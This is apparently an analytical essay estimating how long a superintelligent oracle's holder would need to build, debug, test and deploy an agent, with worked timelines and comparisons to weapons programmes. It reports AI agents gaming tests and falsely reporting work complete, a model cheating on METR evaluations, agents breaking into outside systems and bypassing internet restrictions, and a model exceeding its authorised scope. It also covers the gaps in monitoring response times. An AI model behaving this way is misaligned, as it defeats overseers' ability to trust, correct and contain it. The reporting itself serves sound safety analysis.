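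The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field. In Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also argues that if a model could learn on the job as people do, there would be little point in teaching it to use web browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time. He therefore finds it odd that people who expect human-like learning soon are so enthusiastic about this approach.

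Much of this dispute is about whether AI can become superintelligent without more data, which doesn't matter to anyone who already has a superintelligent oracle. The oracle may know a better way of learning, and it could write the worked examples itself. At 500 tokens a second per chip, the rate in the earlier example, 10,000 chips could write a trillion tokens in a little over two days. If the oracle needed 100 times as much computation per token as the model in that example, the same job would take more than seven months, which is longer than the model would take to train.

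The oracle can't supply knowledge that isn't recorded in anything it has seen. It may understand accounting perfectly without knowing that one company's invoices always arrive with the wrong date. An agent could pick up some of this on the job if it learns quickly enough. If it can't, four months of recording would take longer than the 84-day training run, and more chips would not shorten the recording. A holder who wants an agent within days would therefore start with work that a computer can check or that people have already documented in detail, and programming meets both conditions.

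## Debugging and checking the design

A superintelligent oracle would presumably write better code than any programmer, but its agent still might not work the first time the holder runs it. The oracle could make design errors or lack facts about the holder's machines, data and software. Hardware can also break, especially during a long training run.

If the oracle's box includes a computer that can run code, the oracle can test the design before answering. A new model is probably the hardest part to get right in advance, because its behavior depends on how its training turns out, and nobody knows how to work that out in detail without doing the training. A superintelligence might predict it far better than people can, but the oracle's holder shouldn't count on a perfect prediction.

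Missing facts would cause trouble even if the design had no errors. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. One agent failed to install the software it needed for eight papers with publicly released code, data and weights. In five of those cases, a package had no version for the type of processor in the researchers' cluster. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. A superintelligence could run into the same problems if nobody told it which processors the holder had, or if the holder's documentation was wrong.

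The holder can supply many of these facts at the start, for example by asking the oracle for a short program that lists the chips, memory and software versions, running it, and pasting the results into the next question. The holder learns other facts only when something goes wrong. For example, there may be no record anywhere that the accounting system cuts off long customer names.

### Hardware that fails during training

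Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, published in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of the stops. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time training because software restarted the run automatically.

A newer Meta run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and spent 95 to 97% of its time training, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Llama 3.1's rate was higher, at about 3.8, calculated with eight chips to a server.

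Larger clusters have a harder time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the rate on 32,000 chips would suggest. One failure normally stops every chip, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes. The share of time left for training is therefore

1 − 10/18 = 44%.

Their remedy is to divide the chips into groups that each train on part of the text, so that when a chip fails, only its group has to restart. On about 98,000 chips, this cut the stoppage to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. A run that needed 10 days of uninterrupted computing would then take 12.5 days instead of about 23. An oracle can't prevent chips from failing, but it can include good recovery code in the design.

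Recovery code doesn't help much when a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven servers, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

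Someone who only post-trains an existing model can mostly ignore such failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips. At that rate, a job on 100 chips would fail about once every 16 days, so a post-training run of a day and a half would probably finish without a failure.

### How long repairs take

When the agent doesn't work, the holder can go back to the oracle. In each round, the holder runs a test, then a person reports the result and applies the oracle's fix. If the oracle answers almost at once, then

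repair time = number of rounds × (time to run a test + time for a person to report it and apply the fix).

If each version of the design has the same chance p of working, the holder will need 1/p rounds on average. If the design is a scaffold, a test takes 5 minutes, and a person needs 20 minutes to describe the failure and install the new code, each failed round takes 25 minutes. If the design is a new model with a fault that appears only after 10 days of training, and a person needs half a day to investigate and apply the fix, each failed round takes 10.5 days.

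| Chance that each version works | Average rounds | Scaffold, 5-minute tests | New model, 10-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 210 days |
| 50% | 2 | 50 minutes | 21 days |
| 90% | 1.1 | 28 minutes | 12 days |

An oracle that is usually wrong can still produce a working agent in a day if tests are quick, but when each test takes 10 days, the quality of the design changes the conversion time by months. The first 10-day test is also the training run, so only later runs add to that time.

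The holder can avoid repeating some of the work. Training a small version of the model first may expose a fault within hours, although some faults appear only at full size. If a run goes wrong on day 10 and the holder has a sound copy of the weights from day 8, only two days of training are lost. But if the fault was in the training data from the beginning, the saved copies are useless.

The time people add to each round of debugging depends on how strictly they confine the oracle. If they inspect every answer and release one a day, 20 rounds take 20 days, even if the tests take only minutes. It would be much faster to have a program pass the error messages to the oracle and install its replies, but the oracle would then be acting as an agent itself.

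### How well current AI works from a description

Researchers can't yet test designs from a superintelligence, but they have measured how well today's AI systems turn a written description into working research code.

PaperBench, a 2025 test, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers without the original code and grades the results against a detailed checklist. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 60% of the points, though on only three of PaperBench's 20 papers.

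An agent can earn a partial score and still not work. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI systems on 93 papers, mostly from fields outside machine learning such as antenna design and chemistry. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% of the points and about six hours per paper, but it fully reproduced only 13 papers, which required more than 90% of the points. For 71 of the papers, no system achieved a full reproduction. Astra scored 73% on setting up the scientific model, 69% on running it, and 53% on showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

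Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the papers they tested by whether code, data and weights had been released. The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the papers that came with all three, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time allowed, so most did not run out. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote code for the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents might do considerably better.

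These scores probably make conversion look harder than it would be. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paper is a summary that leaves out many details. Whoever replicates it has to find them by experiment, but an oracle could write out every detail, including the code. The holder would then be in roughly the position of agents that had the original code, data and weights, and even those agents failed on most papers.

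Two case studies are more encouraging about the engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem unaided, though people had to fix one bug in the scaffold. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

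The original authors nevertheless rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and did not change course when reviews were bad. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, an oracle's holder would need help mainly with the engineering, because the oracle could supply the research judgement. A holder without skilled engineers might use ordinary agents to install the design, run the tests and write up the failures.

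### Code that passes the tests and misses the point

The holder has to tell the oracle what the agent should do, and tests are a convenient way to specify it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show what can go wrong in *Building to the Test*. They asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild the software for an interactive data table as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. They then compared the result with the original using 222 tests. In some of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked, but they never saw the tests' code.

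Agents without the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the 11 runs where agents used the tests, their work passed 221 or 222. But the tests had to run on a demonstration program that used the library, and in seven of those runs the agent put at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration, leaving the matching part of the library missing or unused. In one run the agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and reported that the work was complete.

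Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Some agents had instructions to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", but two of the three GPT-5.5 runs with those instructions still went wrong.

A superintelligence might not make the same mistake, especially if it understood what the holder wanted. But if it did, the holder could not detect the mistake from the test score. Secret tests wouldn't reveal it either if none of them covered the requirement that the design had missed. Somebody would also have to inspect the design or try to use it for its real purpose.

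### What a careful holder would test

Checking is partly optional, because a holder who trusts the design can put the agent to work as soon as it runs. A careful holder would first run it on isolated copies of the real systems and give it old jobs whose correct results are known. They would also cut off its access to a tool mid-job to see how it coped, and check that it stopped when told to.

The agent has to pass many tests before the holder can be confident that serious failures are rare. If it completes N independent tasks without a serious failure, the holder can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such tasks is below 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. If each task takes an hour, 100 copies can finish in 30 hours. But if a person needs five minutes to judge each result, the judging takes 250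 hours, or a little over three working days for ten people. Work that a computer can grade is much quicker to check.

Some faults appear only after an agent has run for a long time. When an agent's record of its work grows too long for the model to read, most scaffolds replace it with a summary. Salle and colleagues tested this on a task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and after ten summaries about two were missing. An agent might therefore follow all its instructions in an hour-long test but lose some of them by the second day. To guard against this, the holder must either test the agent for as long as it will run in practice or have the scaffold repeat the rules after every summary.

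Tests can also fail to provide an answer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on METR's tasks so often that METR could not produce a usable measurement, according to R&D World. And success in tests covers only the situations tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". These estimates don't include any time for settling the separate question of whether the agent would be loyal to its holder.

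### Models that existed but stayed on hold

AI companies rarely publish the date when a model finishes training, so outsiders can only roughly estimate how long the companies spend on checks. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. The gap now seems to be shorter. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that its own tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later. The testing had started before the announcement, however, and some of Astra's training may have overlapped with the testing.

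Those weeks included an unusual delay. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve its security, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because of the pause and further safety work.

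Much of the delay came from rebuilding the systems the models ran on. OpenAI says it reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A significant number had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A holder without a secure place to test an agent would also have to build one, though the oracle could design it while the holder looked for chips.

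In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Later that month, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The checks led OpenAI to cancel the release, not just delay it by a few weeks.

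A holder who wants one agent for private use can skip some of the tests needed for public release, when millions of strangers will use the model and some will try to misuse it. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's August measures included pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, so such work had evidently already begun. Even a careful private holder would therefore probably need less time than companies take between training and release.

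Safeguards that stay on after the agent starts can also slow it down. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as hacking and interrupt it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In some products, the user then has to review the action before the agent can continue.

### The pressure to skip checks

A holder who thinks a rival has a similar oracle may not want to spend even a few days on testing. AI companies face a milder form of this pressure. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that OpenAI's new safety measures might put it on a slower release schedule than Anthropic as both companies prepared to go public. Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

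People in a hurry sometimes skip tests, as the US Air Force did in 1991 when it dropped one test bomb instead of about 30. Skipping tests can be riskier with software, because a fault can make it fail everywhere at once, whereas a faulty bomb fails in one place.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American computer-security company, sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike later reviewed the failure and found that a bug in the program that checked such files had let this one through. The company had trusted the program, partly because earlier files of the same kind had worked, and had sent the file to all its customers at once. Trying it on a few machines first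 would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

The repair took much longer than the mistake because many of the computers could no longer start properly, so people had to delete the file from them one by one. It took about ten days for 99% of the computers with CrowdStrike's software to come back online. In terms of the repair formula, one round was enough, but applying the fix to so many machines took days.

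An agent with a serious fault could spread damage at a similar speed, and close monitoring might not prevent this. Under the rules OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, automatic monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, according to Fortune. Staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. So an agent could still act for about an hour before anyone stopped it, and CrowdStrike's file did its damage in little more than an hour.

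A holder can greatly reduce this risk by starting with one copy, then running a hundred, and adding the rest only if those work properly. This would delay the benefits of having many copies, but it wouldn't lengthen the conversion time. Only checks made before the first copy starts would lengthen it. For a scaffold whose work a computer can grade, 30 hours of testing could easily take longer than all the repairs.

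## From a running agent to effects in the world

A working agent can't do much until it has access to the systems where the work happens. It needs accounts, permissions, data and tools, and may also need money and people who will cooperate with it.

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay suppliers. The agent needs a login to the accounting system, authority to approve payments, the records of past invoices, a connection to the bank and a budget. The bank also has to accept instructions from a program, and the suppliers have to answer its emails. The company's administrator can create the login in minutes, but the bank might take weeks to agree.

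Most of these arrangements don't depend on the details of the agent design, so the holder can make them while a model is training, or even before putting the question to the oracle. If the holder starts them all at once, integration takes about as long as the slowest one and may add nothing to the conversion time. A holder who contacts the bank only when the agent is ready will have to wait the full few weeks.

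### Why useful technologies can take decades to spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform society, much longer than its abilities take to improve. They argue that AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications each advance on their own timescale.

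Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples of the stages. Invention produces a method, such as the language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion begins with early adopters, who might use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and continues as people adapt their lives and work to the technology. He stresses the big gap between models and products, and that a model's test scores don't show whether a product is useful.

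An oracle would help most with the early stages, since it could supply the method and write the application. It could help much less with diffusion, which depends on the decisions of many people. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell, an online journal, points out that nobody can speed up innovation and diffusion just by buying more chips.

Earlier technologies spread slowly for similar reasons. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought Britain productivity gains only after 1830, although James Watt's improved engine had been on sale since the 1770s. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a share of the economy to have much effect on overall productivity. Firms also had to reorganise to get the full gains. They moved workers into factories to use steam, rebuilt production lines to use electricity, and changed their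 administration to use computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of the same pattern in early AI use, citing a 2024 finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic writing as oliviahelens disputes how they use these figures. People certainly use AI much more now than they did then.

However, steam's slow effect on the whole economy is a poor guide to conversion time, which ends with the first useful job. Watt's early engines pumped water out of mines as soon as their owners had installed them, half a century before steam visibly raised national productivity. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would come mostly after an agent's first useful job, and it matters to a holder whose aims require many other people to change what they do.

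### What companies had gained from agents by 2026

Companies have begun to use agents quickly, but with modest results so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in organisations of all sizes. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June and covered 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

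But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as in 2025. Just 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to it and called its value significant. These figures cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, so they don't isolate the effect of agents. They also depend on respondents' beliefs about their own companies. And a company that uses its savings from AI to lower prices might see no change in earnings.

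Managers also seem to expect changes too soon. In 2025, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had.

Companies that get more from AI tend to reorganise around it. In a McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. One of the researchers concludes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". McKinsey sells advice on such change, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the history of electricity and computers also supports it.

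Progress is fastest where the work is already on computers. About 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents emerged in the first half of 2025 and very quickly came into practical use. 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

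### Much more code and a few more releases

Software should be the easiest case for an agent, because the work and the result are both digital. Even there, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code led to much smaller gains in finished software.

They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared what the two did afterwards. They ran the same comparison on tools that don't use AI to check that the method didn't produce false gains.

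The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks on their own. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents raised the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%.

The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as much code, made 2.8 times as many commits, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and put out only 1.3 times as many releases, which are packaged versions for people to use.

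Demirer and colleagues think that people hold up the later stages, because somebody has to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. As a simple illustration, let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

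output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (C) rises to 2.8 and human effort (H) stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.24. Even unlimited code can't raise it above 1.26 without more human effort. Real software passes through several such stages, and agents help with some of the later ones too, so the formula shows how human effort limits output but can't predict the number of releases.

Finished software then needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people take time to discover good ones, and the data don't show which.

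These results matter less to an oracle's holder than they seem to, because the study doesn't cover software that organisations write for their own use. Someone who wants a program to run their own warehouse doesn't have to attract users in an app store. They could also skip the human review, though using an unchecked design has its own risks.

### A holder who doesn't have to persuade anyone

A holder who wants power, or just an advantage over rivals, could have the agent do purely digital work inside one organisation that the holder already controls. This would avoid most of the slow stage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the wider economy wouldn't need to adopt anything.

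Writing software is one such use, and research is another. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. An agent working on better AI software might need only the holder's own computers and files.

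Finance needs a little more setup, because somebody has to open a trading account and put money in it. The market then supplies trading partners automatically. Profits could still take time to add up. An agent that started with $10 million and earned 1% every trading day, an extraordinary return, would need 232 trading days, or about 11 months, to reach $100 million. Starting with more money would help, but large trades move prices against the trader.

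Cyber operations need the least cooperation, since an attacker doesn't need permission from the owners of the target systems. In tests in 2026, some agents reached outside systems that nobody had connected them to. A holder can therefore get some of the access an agent needs without anyone's agreement, although defenders may notice and cut it off.

A determined holder can integrate an agent faster than an ordinary company can, for several reasons. The holder can choose one job for which the data and permissions already exist, while a company that wants higher earnings has to improve many jobs at once. If the holder controls the systems, it doesn't have to persuade anyone to grant access. It may also accept mistakes that would drive away a company's customers. Companies gain most when they redesign their work around AI, and the holder could set up a new unit around the agent from the start,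 with no old habits to change.

McKinsey found that about one in five organisations limit their use of AI because it costs too much to run. A holder with enough chips would also avoid this problem.

But disorganized records can slow even a determined leader. If a ministry keeps its files in 40 incompatible databases, its minister can order the staff to give an agent access to all of them within a day, but somebody still has to find out what the entries mean. The agent could do much of this itself, and faster than people, except where only a retired employee knows the answer. A state is also larger and more complicated than almost any company, so a head of government could find it harder than a chief executive to integrate an agent widely, despite having far more legal power.

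Outsiders may not cooperate, however determined the holder is. Banks may freeze unusual payments, and suppliers may refuse to sign a contract with a program. A holder who wants to keep the agent secret must also limit how many people know about it, since any of them could reveal it. That leaves fewer people to help with the integration, and someone who doesn't know about the agent might block its accounts.

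It is harder to say how much of the companies' delay comes from the agents themselves. An agent designed by a superintelligence could probably read the manuals, write its own connecting software and make fewer mistakes, so its holder might trust it with more. That would speed up integration for ordinary companies too, but the survey can't show by how much, because its respondents were using the agents of mid-2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also warns that a technology's social effects emerge from its interaction with people and are hard to predict from the technology alone. A holder who understood every line of the agent's code could therefore still be wrong about how customers, officials or soldiers would respond to it.

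### When the holder wants something physical

If the holder wants missiles, robots or factories, the agent has to go through the same stages as any other builder, so a missile could still be years away.

The agent can help more than an oracle could. When people build from an oracle's blueprint and a part arrives in the wrong size, someone has to notice, describe the problem to the oracle and pass on the answer. An agent with access to cameras, stock records and email could notice the problem, change the drawings and order a replacement. Copies of it could supervise every workbench at all hours. It could also directly run any machines that already take instructions from computers.

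This help would shorten only part of the work. Suppose a missile takes 12 months to go from blueprint to first working unit, and 4 of those months are lost to late orders, unanswered questions and mistakes in following instructions. An agent that prevented all of this delay would finish in 8 months. If people consulting the oracle could prevent half of it, they would finish in 10, only two months later. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the agent's own short conversion time may matter little to someone who wants a physical product. The oracle could have supplied the blueprint on the first day, so the agent's only advantage is that it manages the work better.

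The agent could get round this in two ways. It could use machines that already exist, so a holder who owns a fleet of software-controlled drones might need no manufacturing. Or it could earn money and buy what the holder needs, which would be quick for goods in stock and slow for goods made to order.

### An industrial explosion after a software explosion

Over a longer period, agents could speed up the physical work as well. Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to cause a technology explosion, with perhaps a century of progress in a decade. It expects an industrial explosion to follow, meaning a rapid and sustained increase in industrial growth.

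Adding machines now brings diminishing gains because people still have to build, operate and maintain them. If AI and skilled robots could do almost all of that work, they could mine the materials, make the parts and build new factories, power plants and robots. Each round of production would increase the industrial capacity available for the next. Forethought estimates that output could double every few years or even every few months at current rates of building factories and robots. It notes that living things copy themselves much faster, so the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks or days.

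Even fast doubling takes time when it starts from a small base. An industry that started with one fully automated robot factory would need ten doublings to reach about a thousand. That would take five years if it doubled every six months, and ten months if it doubled every month.

Early growth would be slower still because, according to Forethought, people would have to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots. Agents could speed it up by designing the robots and managing the workers who assemble them. Robots would also need to become cheaper and more skilful. In 2025 Forethought compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though it said they were improving rapidly.

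Forethought treats robot skill mainly as a software problem that better AI would solve, and cost as something that falls with production experience. Its example is solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same path, making a thousand times as many would cut their cost by about 96%, but somebody would have to pay for the expensive early ones.

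Forethought acknowledges that experiments and equipment could also delay the technology explosion. It expects a large supply of AI thinking to get more out of each experiment, since it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to planning the most useful ones. But a holder whose weapon depends on a six-month test of one material would still have to wait for that test.

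Forethought does not think the need for physical work would protect anyone for long. Rulers now depend on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but a ruler with loyal AI officials and an automated army might no longer need them. Forethought suggests that a leading technology company could build such an army very rapidly during an industrial explosion. The need for people's cooperation, which now delays integration, would then matter less. But the ruler or company would still depend on other people while agents and workers were building the army.

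### A world of tools and a world of agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people to work and do research. In Agent World, it can also replace them, and agents can eventually help to make more agents. Neither is a forecast, and Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved the problems of safety and control.

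In both worlds, an economy's output Y depends on its physical capital K (such as machines and buildings), its technology A and its labour. With H human workers, Tool World produces

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65,

while Agent World produces

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65,

where N is the number of agents and ω is how much work each agent does compared with a person, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. If Agent World had as many agents as workers and ω were 1, its labour would double. With the same capital and technology, output would rise by only 57%, because the machines and buildings would not have doubled too.

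Agents also do research, which improves A, and the economy makes more agents by investing in compute. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Output grew by an average of 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, and by 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise these averages. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%, which would make its economy only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. In 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and compute was scarce, Tool World finished ahead.

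In Sytsma's model, firms adopt agents without resistance or disruption. Even so, Agent World pulls clearly ahead only after 10 to 15 years in most runs, because the economy has to build up the compute that agents run on. Its lead depends most on how many agents each unit of compute can support and how much the economy invests in compute. Removing every social obstacle would therefore not be enough to transform an economy quickly, at least if agents need as much compute as Sytsma usually assumes.

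In Sytsma's model, economies where agents make up 10 to 50% of researchers grow only slightly faster than Tool World, and the very large gains come when the share passes 90%. This threshold depends heavily on the model's assumptions about research, but it is a reason to expect large economic effects to arrive long after the first agent starts work.

Unlike Sytsma's economies, an oracle's holder may already have enough chips for a large number of agents, and can gain an advantage over rivals without raising national output. The AI in Tool World is also much weaker than a superintelligent oracle, since it makes each human researcher only 10 to 90% more productive. An oracle that could answer almost any scientific question would presumably help far more, so the economic gap between an oracle and an agent might be smaller than the gap between Sytsma's worlds. The remaining gap would come largely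 from the time people take to carry out the oracle's advice.

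## Total times in worked cases and the warning they leave

A holder can't train a model before getting the chips, or test it before training it, so the times for compute, training and debugging add up. Integration can overlap with them if it starts on the first day. When stages overlap completely, only the longest one counts, which gives

conversion time = the longer of (compute + training + debugging) and integration.

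US intelligence agencies once made this kind of calculation about Iran. When negotiators finished the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb and about a year for the rest of the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). The agencies assumed Iran could do both at once, so they estimated that a finished bomb would take about one year in total.

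When nobody knows how long overlapping stages will take, the expected total can still be longer than the average for any one stage, because the holder has to wait for the slowest. Suppose two overlapping stages each have an even chance of taking 2 days or 10. Each takes 6 days on average, but both finish in 2 days only a quarter of the time, so the pair takes 8 days on average.

### Four agent designs and two weapons

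The table gives low, middle and high times for four conversions. "Reported" figures come from real projects or official forecasts. "Calculated" figures are worked out from earlier examples, such as scaffold repairs that take 25 minutes a round. The rest are guesses. In the low case, every stage goes well and the holder skips all the checks.

| Case and stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
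| All agent designs: integration, from day one | 0 | 3 days | 28 days | Guess: access already exists; a few people have to grant it; a bank takes four weeks |
| Scaffold: compute | 0 | 0 | 2 days | Guess: the model is already running; the same; the holder has to rent 16 chips |
| Scaffold: debugging and checks | 1 hour | 1.6 days | 21 days | Calculated: 2 rounds; 20 rounds and 30 hours of checks; 20 rounds at one a day and the same checks |
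| Scaffold: total | 1 hour | 3 days | 28 days | Formula |
| Post-training: compute | 0 | 3 days | 14 days | Guess: the holder owns 100 chips; rents them easily; rents them in a shortage |
| Post-training: training | 0.5 days | 1.5 days | 3 days | Reported for small models (low and high); calculated for a large one (middle) |
| Post-training: debugging and checks | 0 | 3.3 days | 15 days | Calculated: no failed run; one; four (with 30 hours of checks in the last two) |
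| Post-training: total | 0.5 days | 8 days | 32 days | Formula |
| New model: compute | 0 | 2 days | 14 days | Guess: time to clear other work off the holder's 200,000 H100s |
| New model: training | 9 days | 86 days | 171 days | Calculated: a recipe ten times as efficient; the 84-day run; the same run at half the utilisation (all plus post-training) |
| New model: debugging and checks | 0 | 12 days | 173 days | Calculated: no fault; 10 days of training lost; the whole run repeated |
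| New model: total | 9 days | 100 days | 358 days | Formula |
| New chips: compute | 6 months | 18 months | 60 months | Guess: an existing factory prints them at once; the wait matches Anthropic's longest for ordinary chips; TSMC's longest times for a new factory |
| New chips: training | 0.3 months | 3 months | 6 months | As for the new model |
| New chips: debugging and checks | 0 | 6 months | 12 months | Guess: no fault; one faulty version of the chip; the same and a repeated training run |
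| New chips: total | 6 months | 27 months | 78 months | Formula |
| Ordinary weapon | 5 years | 12 years | 14 years | Reported: F-15EX; average of major US programmes; new engines for the B-52 |
| Emergency weapon | 13 days | 28 days | 143 days | Reported: the 1991 bunker-busting bomb, from approval; the same bomb, from the start; the XP-80 prototype, before its first flight |

In the middle case, an ordinary weapon takes nearly 1,500 times as long as a scaffold. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the weapon's 12 years include much of its design work. The times for emergency weapons overlap with those for most of the agent designs. The 1991 bomb took 28 days, longer than the middle case for post-training but less than a third of the middle case for a new model.

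The totals in the low and high columns are less likely than the figures that make them up. If compute, training and debugging each had a one-in-four chance of going as well as the low column assumes, and the chances were independent, all three would go that well in only one of 64 conversions. But the chances are linked, since a very good design probably shortens both training and debugging.

### What changes each total most

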